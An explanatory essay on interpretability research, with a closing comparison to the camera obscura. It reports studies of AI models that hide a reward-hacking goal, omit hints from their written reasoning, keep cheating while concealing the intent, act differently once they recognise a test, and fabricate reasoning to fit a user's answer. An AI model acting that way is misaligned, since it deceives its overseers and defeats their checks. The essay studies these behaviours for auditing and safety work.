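Circuit A: h₁ = max(0, x + y), h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
Circuit B: h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), output = h₁ + h₂

In circuit B, one unit responds to "x but not y" and the other to "y but not x".

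| x, y | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree in every row, so only the hidden units show which circuit a network uses. Training can also produce different mechanisms for the same behavior. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks that learned to detect whether a sequence so far contains an odd number of ones, which for two digits is our "exactly one". All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

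Inspection is not always enough, because one network can contain both circuits. Suppose a network adds the outputs of A and B and answers 1 when the total is at least 1. It still answers correctly if we delete either A or B alone, so a researcher who looks for units that reproduce the behaviour by themselves could truthfully report either circuit. We can also interpret the units in more than one way. If we read a 1 from A's second unit as "true", the unit computes "both", and if we read it as "false", the unit computes "not both". Either reading works if we interpret the rest of the circuit to match.

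In 2025, Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate explanation of small networks that computed logical functions and counted the valid ones. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several error-free circuits in a network, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

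Non-uniqueness also seems to occur outside toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports it in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that faithful circuits with little overlap exist for the same task and relates this to the large number of possible circuits. When many small contributions add up to a decision, different selections of them can give nearly the same total, much as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. It found alternative circuits often when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less often when it was high.

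### Can any algorithm be made to fit any network?

Researchers often begin with an algorithm and test whether a network implements it. One such test is an interchange intervention. In circuit B, for example, we can run x = 0 and y = 1, record that h₂ is 1, then run x = 0 and y = 0 but overwrite h₂ with the recorded value. The output changes from 0 to 1, as it should if h₂ stands for "y but not x". *Causal abstraction* generalises this test by using a map between the network's hidden values and the algorithm's variables. An algorithm passes if interventions on its variables and on the corresponding hidden values have matching effects.

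Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty if the map can be as complicated as we like, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one after another, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that suitable values in each layer can produce any output. It also assumes that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's order of steps. Since every layer preserves the input, a powerful enough map can extract it and run the algorithm itself.

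Sutter and colleagues also produced this effect in experiments. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task perfectly fitted even untrained models with random weights. With a linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden values, the fit was close to perfect only once the largest model had finished training, so restricting the map made the test informative again. But there is evidence that networks store some information in ways that linear maps miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

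The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent agreement with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their most flexible map. Causal abstraction can still be useful if researchers restrict the map in advance and test it on new cases. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the standard definition is also all-or-nothing, although real explanations are often partial, and suggests measuring the distance between the network's computation and the explanation. Even with a better map or measure, people would have to decide, when they define what they mean by an explanation, how complicated a translation can be before it stops describing the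 network.

### Are rival explanations harmless?

Two partial accounts of a network are sometimes compatible. A full account of the combined network would list both circuits and state that either is enough, and a better search tool could find both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this view, since the circuits it compares differ in structure but carry out the same function, as different biological structures sometimes do.

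Other disagreements come from the tests. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that rephrasing the prompts can lead to a substantially different circuit, and develops guarantees of stability. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* compares two ways of disabling neurons, setting their values to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs. The two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. The usual criteria for a good circuit can also mislead. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes circuits that count as faithful, complete and minimal but contain smaller circuits that also meet all three criteria. This can happen when two components cancel each other out, because removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. More careful definitions and methods could fix problems like these, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026)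 pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Rival explanations matter when they lead to different predictions. Circuits A and B give the same outputs when the inputs are zeros and ones, but when both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Anyone who wants to use the network on new kinds of input or change one of its units has to know which circuit it contains. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits in its experiments were not functionally interchangeable. The paper addresses what happens when someone files an explanation as evidence.

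A bank might have a motive to choose among possible explanations. Suppose its network contains two circuits, each of which is enough to refuse a particular applicant, and one of them relies on his address. The bank could file the other circuit as its explanation, which would pass a test of whether it reproduces the refusal. Changing the applicant's address would not expose the omission, because the other circuit would still refuse him. A regulator would have to change the address for applicants whom the other circuit would accept to discover its role.

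## How much of a large model can researchers inspect today?

A regulator who suspects that a bank's network contains a second circuit can test it by varying the applicants' addresses, or she can look for the circuit inside the network. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could look inside. He names Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt it systematically. Much of the work since then concerns large language models, networks that predict the next word or piece of a word (a *token*). Researchers can now identify some of the concepts such a model uses and trace some of the steps between them, but they succeed for only a minority of answers and usually can't tell how much they have missed.

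### Why single neurons reveal little

Most of the units in a language model, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one concept. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a pattern across many neurons instead of a neuron of its own.

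Two neurons are enough to hold three concepts, if their values can be negative:

cat = (1, 0)
invoice = (−0.5, 0.87)
Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers can multiply each neuron's value by the corresponding number in the concept's pattern, add the products, and replace a negative total with zero. If the text is only about a cat, the two neurons hold 1 and 0, so "cat" scores 1 and the other two concepts score 0. If the text mentions a cat and an invoice, their patterns add up, and the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87. "Cat" and "invoice" then score about 0.5 each instead of 1, but "Tuesday" scores 0, so researchers can still tell which concepts are present.

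Such interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, and any one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model represents. Thousands of neurons can form a very large number of patterns that barely interfere with each other. Anyone who knows the patterns can still find the concepts, even though the first neuron, which reacts to cats, invoices and Tuesdays, might seem meaningless on its own.

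### Finding the patterns

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that searches for these patterns. It takes the values x of a layer's neurons, turns them into a much longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures how much the copy x̂ differs from the original. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The total is then lowest when the autoencoder represents a sentence about a cat with a single "cat" feature, whose pattern is stored in D. Researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts to look for.

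Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label. These labels can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers studied how a model adds, they at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the mistake because they were able to check every addition problem in the range, which nobody can do with every possible input for a feature that seems to represent "harmful request". Features can also be too narrow. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

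### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features shows which concepts are present but not how one leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the neurons compute instead of just copying their values. They then built a more readable replacement model, with the transcoder's 30 million features in place of the neurons.

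For a single prompt, the input to each feature t in the replacement model is a plain sum over the earlier features s:

input to t = Σ (activity of s × weight from s to t) + constant + error

The error is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An *attribution graph* has an arrow for each large contribution. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings by hand.

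One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

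This describes only the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on Haiku itself, much as one can overwrite a hidden value in the "exactly one" network. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

| Change inside Haiku | Result |
|:---|:---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
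| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland. The last result is the most persuasive, because neither Texas nor California appears in the prompt or the answer. If Haiku had relied on the shortcut alone, swapping the state should have made no difference.

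### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly judge that they gained "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They understand a much smaller share of the model itself. They published the successes, and they say that even those capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The largest gap in the graphs is attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. The graphs take the attention pattern on each prompt as given, without explaining it. Suppose the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended, and 1945 is option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the text of that option, but it leaves out the key step, which is how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

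Sometimes error terms obscure the explanation. When Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a garbled request for malware, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly everything in the graph for the garbled words was error. In other cases, the explanation depends on a feature that was inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and familiar names turn them off. Explaining why Haiku invents a fact about a half-familiar person requires knowing why those features were inactive, but the graph normally includes only active features.

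The replacement model may also reach the same values as the original by a different mechanism. When the researchers disturbed a feature, their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later. Together with the theorems on rival explanations, this is a reason to treat a graph as a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model.

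### Dark matter

In 2024 Olah compared features too rare to find to dark matter, which astronomers infer from its gravity but cannot see. An autoencoder learns a feature only if the feature reduces the total error enough to justify including it. Anthropic trained its largest transcoder for Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would have appeared there about 16 times, so leaving it out would have added almost nothing to the total error.

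In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. A larger dictionary would probably contain more, but it would take more compute and bring diminishing returns.

Researchers can measure how much of a layer's activity the features they have identified fail to reproduce, but they can't tell from that number what is missing. It could be trivia about boroughs or the concept behind a very rare failure that worries a regulator.

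### Can inspection find a planted fault?

Researchers can test an inspection method without knowing everything in a model by hiding something in it and checking whether the method finds it. Anthropic did this in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, even where those programs reward the wrong thing, such as chocolate in a recipe that doesn't need it. They also trained the model not to admit this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

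The experiment is good evidence that access helps. Interpretability's contribution is less clear, because the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. They were also looking for a fault that researchers had planted, and a fault that arises by accident may be less distinct.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model's behaviour. When asked about law schools, it gave a sensible list but ended by abruptly reminding the user to call the emergency services. Of 50 continuations they sampled from that point, 42 per cent gave this advice and 56 per cent urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features for reward models' biases cut these figures to 6 per cent and zero. To their surprise, these features were active in every conversation, even when the biases were irrelevant. But when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup,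 most of the influence came from other features, apparently because training had also taught it this behaviour directly.

Google DeepMind got more disappointing results from sparse autoencoders in 2025. Its researchers compared them with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the neurons' values fitted to labelled examples, for detecting prompts with harmful intent. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that it had not been fitted to. A detector built from one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One built from about twenty features could, but it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

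These results are compatible. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, so it is useful to someone who already knows what to look for, and the auditing teams did not. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that coming up with the hypothesis is often the hardest part. A bank that wants to know whether its model represents an applicant's ethnicity should probably fit a probe, but it has more reason to try the autoencoder if it wants to know whether anything unexpected affects its scores.

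### Training a model to be readable

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. In November 2025 OpenAI reported an attempt to keep networks from becoming tangled in the first place. Its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

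Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to describe in a sentence or two. One closes quotation marks in computer code. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to where the closing mark belongs. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

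OpenAI estimated that these small, understandable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. With that much computing, researchers could have both understandability and ability at this small scale, a partial exception to Wolfram's view that people can't have both understandable networks and the power of current ones. A hundredfold increase would be prohibitive for a commercial chatbot, so in practice developers still have to choose.

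### Words a model is ready to use

The most recent large study takes a different route. Instead of trying to list every concept, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for those that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, asks how a small change in a layer's values would change what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. The answer for one prompt would depend on its particular wording, so they average over a thousand prompts:

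J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
scores = U J h

Here h stands for a layer's values at one token, and h_final for the last layer's values at that token or a later one. U is the model's own table for turning final values into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lens rescales the values before applying U. The result is a ranked list of words for any point in the computation.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list, though it appeared nowhere in the text. When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the later layers, followed by "seven". They could also change the model's internal contents. In one test, the model had to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" internally before it answered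 made it say "rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the model's activity that these words account for the J-space. It makes up at most 10 per cent of the variance in any layer, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time, with changes of equal size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

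Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. If researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" there while the model reads a Spanish passage, it identifies the language as French and gives "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when its task is to continue the passage, it still writes in Spanish. An auditor can therefore use the J-space to read intermediate steps that the model needs for flexible reasoning, but harmful behavior that training has made automatic might never appear there.

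In models trained to misbehave, the lens found traces of the training. For one model that tended to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick" at the start of its answers, even when the model behaved normally. In some safety tests, words like "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model had identified the scenario as a test, and removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared in the original test.

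Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about relying on the lens. It lists only single tokens, so "prompt injection" (a hostile instruction hidden in text the model reads) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related, and no one can make sense of some lists. The researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every sophisticated plan.

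Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. His results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. He considers a rival explanation of the two-step answers. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital and arrive at Paris directly, without representing France as a separate step. Swapping France for another country should then work about as well as swapping Paris for another city. In Anthropic's models, swapping the country worked much better in the middle layers, but in some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about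 equally well. He still finds the overall evidence for an internal working memory compelling, though he expects the lens to miss things and produce many false positives.

### Can we simply read the model's reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is in ordinary language, so researchers can read it without special tools. It would be the easiest way to inspect a model if it were a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer.

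In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. It slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high score. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the settings their written reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

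Attribution graphs can reveal such an omission. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to calculate five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, which it could not do, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value that fitted. Even an honest-looking account of simple arithmetic can be wrong. When asked how it added two numbers, Haiku described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, but inside the model one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

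Written reasoning is still useful despite these cases. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but on a problem near the limit of its abilities it probably has to store intermediate results in the text. Nanda thinks this makes important information more likely to appear there, and that monitoring the text is one of the more promising safeguards for the near future. A long and complicated plan is therefore more likely to show up in the text than a small bias. A refused applicant may be the victim of a small bias, and so shouldn't simply trust the model's explanation.

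Developers also cannot assume that a model's written reasoning will remain as informative as it is now. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning, but it often kept cheating.

### How much confidence could inspection ever give?

The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda, one of the field's founders, now considers its most ambitious vision "probably dead", because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's main concern is negative findings. Finding a circuit for deception would be informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. They have no known correct answer to check against, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model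 or 99.99 per cent to rule deception out. He suspects that networks combine some tidy mechanisms with a long tail of half-learned special cases, and guesses that deception would be among the tidy ones. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think that if their own method found nothing, that would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more hopeful. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. The comparison has some force, because Lindsey and colleagues could rerun a prompt with only "Texas" changed, an experiment no one can do on a human brain. But it doesn't resolve Nanda's objection, since biologists can rarely prove that an organism lacks some rare mechanism either. Potts also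 cites practical gains. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it, helped engineers design better models of another type.

Potts concedes that interpretability has no comparable success in safety. His example is the version of ChatGPT that began to flatter its users extravagantly in April 2025. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, opens with the same episode. Goodfire argues that OpenAI's tests gave OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model, and that the problem became apparent only when users reported it. The episode shows why better inspection would be valuable, but not that it would have worked. Potts notes that, as far as the public knows, OpenAI diagnosed the problem by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and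 the model's standing instructions, without finding a circuit responsible.

If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would for now rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Nanda gives similar advice. He also doubts that behavioural tests can give high confidence, since a model may detect that it is being tested, and he wants several imperfect checks that make different mistakes. Probes that take little compute could screen every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to slower methods. He also plans to try the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemini models, mainly as a source of hypotheses, and predicts it will be "moderately useful".

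## What does the comparison with a camera obscura show?

If researchers can inspect only part of a model, it matters whether an instrument can work well while its inside stays dark. The camera obscura, Latin for "dark room", seems to do so. Light enters the room through a small hole and casts an upside-down picture of the scene outside onto the opposite wall. The picture is inverted because light travels in straight lines. A ray from the top of a tree slopes down through the hole and lands near the floor, while a ray from the base slopes up and lands higher on the wall. Left and right are swapped for the same reason.

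People have known about the effect for at least two thousand years. In *Natural Magick*, first published in 1558, the Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta explained how to produce it. He told readers to shut all the windows, make one opening, cover it with a thin sheet of lead or brass, and pierce the sheet with a hole as wide as a little finger. In a passage that Theophanidis quotes in *Image as Translation*, della Porta also told them to stop up every other gap, "lest any light breaking in should spoil all".

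Astronomers were already using such rooms. According to Linda Hall Library's *New Optical Technologies*, the Flemish mathematician Gemma Frisius observed a solar eclipse this way in Leuven on 24 January 1544. The method protected the observer's eyes and let him measure the projected Sun and Moon with a ruler. Astronomers used eclipses to work out differences in longitude and to study how the Sun and Moon move relative to each other.

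### The dark room as a picture of the mind

Crary argues in *The Camera Obscura and Its Subject* that the camera obscura was the dominant model of how an observer comes to know the world from the late 1500s to the end of the 1700s. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the understanding is "not much unlike a closet wholly shut from light", with a small opening that lets in pictures of the things outside. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepted the comparison about a decade later but added that the screen receiving the pictures has folds, which stand for innate knowledge, and is under tension, so that it acts on the pictures.

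In the nineteenth century the same device came to stand for error. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that in ideology "men and their circumstances appear upside-down as in a camera obscura". They thought the inversion came from the way people live, just as the inverted image on the retina comes from the physics of the eye.

Even when the camera obscura was a model of truth, its effect on visitors depended on what they knew. Crary remarks that those who understood the optics saw a demonstration of how pictures form, while others just enjoyed an illusion.

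### The case for darkness

The argument that the camera obscura excuses the opacity of AI models seems to have no standard published version, but one can reconstruct it. A visitor to a camera obscura who dislikes the dark and opens the shutters destroys the picture. The room needs darkness to work, so it would be silly to call the darkness a defect. In the same way, a neural network works by combining far more quantities than anyone can follow, and people who insist on following it will lose what it can do.

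Some writers come close to saying that opacity is what makes AI models work. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a paper on autobiographies generated by language models, takes from Dan McQuillan the idea that machine learning operates "through opacity". It adds that high dimensionality may seem a curse to the people who design and use networks, but also powers those networks. The philosopher Vilém Flusser described the photographic camera as a black box. *Black Box (Apparatus)*, an entry in the unsigned online reference work You On AI Field Guide, extends his idea to AI. It calls the black box "not a design flaw but a functional requirement", arguing that devices become easy to use by hiding their complexity. That is true of cameras, but people benefit from being free to ignore the mechanism, as they do with high-level programming languages.

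Other writers compare AI with optical instruments without defending its opacity. In *A Camera, Not an Engine* (2023), Rao calls modern AI a "data camera". He points out that the James Webb Space Telescope records infrared light rather than manufacturing its pictures, and that software then adds colours people can see. He thinks that AI models likewise reveal patterns that were already in the data, although they seem to generate them. Howarth gives a reason for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Scope Temptation*: telescopes and microscopes generally show things that they did not make.

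Pasquinelli and Joler (2020), in *The Nooscope manifested*, develop the comparison in more detail. They treat machine learning as an instrument for looking at knowledge, with the training data as the object, the learning algorithm as the instrument and the trained model as the resulting representation. Because no lens is perfect, they want people to study how this one distorts. They regard the black-box effect as normal for a young machine, since steam engines ran for some time before anyone had the thermodynamics to explain them. This example doesn't support the case for opacity, because steam engines ran no worse once engineers learned thermodynamics. However, Pasquinelli and Joler call the full interpretability of machine learning models a myth.

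### Why the Moon shrank

The camera obscura was once an opaque instrument too. Astronomers in sixteenth-century Europe used it to measure the Sun but had no correct theory of how the size of the hole affects the image. Many, including Frisius, assumed that the size had no effect if the hole was small enough.

Suppose the hole is 3 mm wide and the screen is 3 m behind it. The Sun spans about 0.0093 radians, or a little over half a degree, according to Grebe-Ellis and Quick (2026), in *From pinhole imaging to planetary orbit*. Through a hole with no width at all, its picture would measure

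0.0093 × 3,000 mm = 27.9 mm

But light from each point of the Sun passes through the whole of a real hole and makes a spot 3 mm wide on the screen. This extends the Sun's image by half that width, 1.5 mm, at every edge, so the image's diameter becomes 30.9 mm.

During a partial eclipse, the bright area is a crescent. Its inner edge is the outline of the Moon, so an astronomer can find the Moon's size by fitting a circle to that edge. The light again spreads by 1.5 mm, this time into the Moon's dark disk, which makes the diameter of the Moon's image 3 mm smaller. If the Moon looks exactly as large as the Sun in the sky, it measures only 24.9 mm on the screen, and the ratio of its measured diameter to the Sun's is 0.81 instead of 1.

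Quick and Grebe-Ellis (2024), in *Kepler's Moon Puzzle*, reproduced the effect with a bright disc for the Sun and a cardboard disc for the Moon, arranged so that both should have measured 30 mm. With a 1 mm hole, the Sun measured 31 mm and the Moon 29 mm. With a 6 mm hole, they measured 36 mm and 24 mm.

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had noticed that the camera made the Sun too large, and he corrected for this by subtracting the width of the hole. He had no full theory to justify the rule, but it worked. For the Moon, however, he needed to add the width. Quick and Grebe-Ellis think that he either left the Moon's picture uncorrected or subtracted the width again, which made the error worse. With the 3 mm hole, the possible treatments give these results:

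| Treatment | Sun | Moon | Moon ÷ Sun |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| No correction | 30.9 mm | 24.9 mm | 0.81 |
| Subtract from the Sun only | 27.9 mm | 24.9 mm | 0.89 |
| Subtract from both | 27.9 mm | 21.9 mm | 0.78 |
| Subtract from the Sun, add to the Moon | 27.9 mm | 27.9 mm | 1.00 |

After the eclipse of 7 March 1598, Brahe wrote in a letter that the Moon looked as if it were "constricted by about 1/5th". He had calculated that it should span 34¾ arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), but in front of the Sun it appeared to span at most 28. The ratio of these figures is also 0.81, but the match is a coincidence, because Brahe was comparing the Moon with his own prediction of its size, not with the Sun. According to modern reconstructions, the Moon spanned just under 33 arcminutes that day. So about 5 arcminutes of the discrepancy came from the camera and how he used it, and nearly 2 came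 from a prediction that was too high.

Brahe looked for the cause in the sky. He concluded that the Moon could never fully cover the Sun, which any total eclipse would refute. He suspected that the strength of the sunlight had something to do with it, put the smaller values into his lunar tables, and told other astronomers. Some proposed that the Moon had a transparent atmosphere that glowed when the Moon was full. Brahe was among the most careful observers of his time, and he was the first to record the size of the hole.

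Johannes Kepler doubted that the Moon changed size. On 10 July 1600 he took a homemade camera nearly 4 m long, with a hole about 6 mm wide, to the marketplace at Graz and measured another eclipse. At first he repeated Brahe's mistake and got a Moon 27 arcminutes and 36 arcseconds wide. The answer occurred to him as he rechecked his measurements after the eclipse, when he began to treat the Sun as an infinite collection of points, each of which projects its own image of the hole.

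In 1604 Kepler published his theory of the camera obscura, together with a model that anyone could build. Grebe-Ellis and Quick (2025), in *The study of shadows*, quote his description. He put a book in a high place to stand for the Sun, and below it a board with a many-sided hole. He ran a thread from one corner of the book through the hole to the floor, then moved it around the edge of the hole and traced its path in chalk, which drew the hole's shape. He repeated this from the other corners and from points along the book's edges, and the small outlines together formed a large outline of the book. The picture in a camera obscura, he wrote, is a mixture of the shape of the light source and the shape of the hole. This also solved the ancient puzzle of why sunlight passing through a square gap makes a round patch, since the Sun's shape dominates far enough behind the gap.

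Kepler knew from the theory which way to correct his measurement, but the correction couldn't make a poor measurement reliable. He had measured the Moon only once, and not accurately. When he added the width of the hole, he got 38′10″, which was obviously too large. He then used a ratio between the Moon and the Sun that he took as given, and arrived at 34′25″.

Observers who have the theory and better equipment can learn much more from the image a hole projects. Grebe-Ellis and Quick projected the Sun over 60 m for a year and measured how the image's size changed with the seasons. From this they calculated the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit, which measures how far it departs from a circle, as 0.0167 ± 0.0030. The accepted value is 0.01671. They also showed that the widening almost disappears if one measures the image only to the point where its brightness has fallen to half. The 30.9 mm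 in the example is the distance between the outermost traces of light. It leaves out diffraction, the bending of light at the edges of the hole, which blurs the outline further.

Ibn al-Haytham worked out a correct theory of the camera obscura in the eleventh century, long before Kepler did. But his treatise on the shape of eclipses existed only in Arabic, and scholars in the West could not read it until the twentieth century. The device was therefore still opaque to Brahe more than five centuries after Ibn al-Haytham had understood it.

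### What kind of darkness?

Kepler's theory explained to astronomers how a camera obscura forms its image. The room had to stay dark for the device to work, but the image was no worse now that they understood it. The case for opacity depends on treating darkness and ignorance as the same thing.

The episode also counts against the boldest claim about opacity, that it is useful in itself. Astronomers had the same pictures before and after 1600, but made fewer mistakes once they knew how the pictures formed.

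The camera obscura was easy to understand, so nobody had to give anything up to use it, which also weakens the comparison. The sizes of the two pictures depend on the angles that the Sun and Moon span, the distance to the screen and the width of the hole. An astronomer can use these to work out in advance what a change will do. If he widens the hole to 6 mm, the ratio of Moon to Sun will fall to 21.9/33.9, or about 0.65. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that it is hard to get this kind of "what if" answer from an opaque model, which is one reason people think such models limit scientific understanding. A bank, for example, has to run its network again to find out what a different income would do.

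A person can also walk into the camera obscura and hold a sheet of paper anywhere between the hole and the wall. The paper shows the same scene as the wall, and della Porta noted that the picture becomes smaller and clearer as the paper approaches the hole. Researchers can look inside a neural network too, but the values halfway through it do not look like anything in particular.

Finally, an astronomer can compare the picture with the scene. Brahe knew that something was wrong because he had other measurements of the Moon. Some users of neural networks can also check a prediction, for instance by determining a protein's structure in the laboratory, but a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid the loan.

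Even where a comparison is possible, it may not show where the error lies. Brahe's correction was right for the Sun but had the wrong sign for the Moon. A bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it finds that its network overstates the risk of salaried applicants by three points, and subtracts three points from every score. If the network had been understating the risk of self-employed applicants by three points, their scores would now be six points too low. To avoid this, the bank would have to test the two groups separately, which it would only think to do if it suspected that they differed.

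*Seeing Darkness* (Pavlik, 2026) describes the "Space Zoom" photographs taken by Samsung phones, in which neural networks add lunar textures learned in advance, even when the sensor hasn't captured that detail. A pinhole blurs every scene by the same rule, but these additions depend on what the network has learned about the Moon. Leibniz's folded screen is a better model of this than Locke's closet, because traces of earlier experience shape the new picture.

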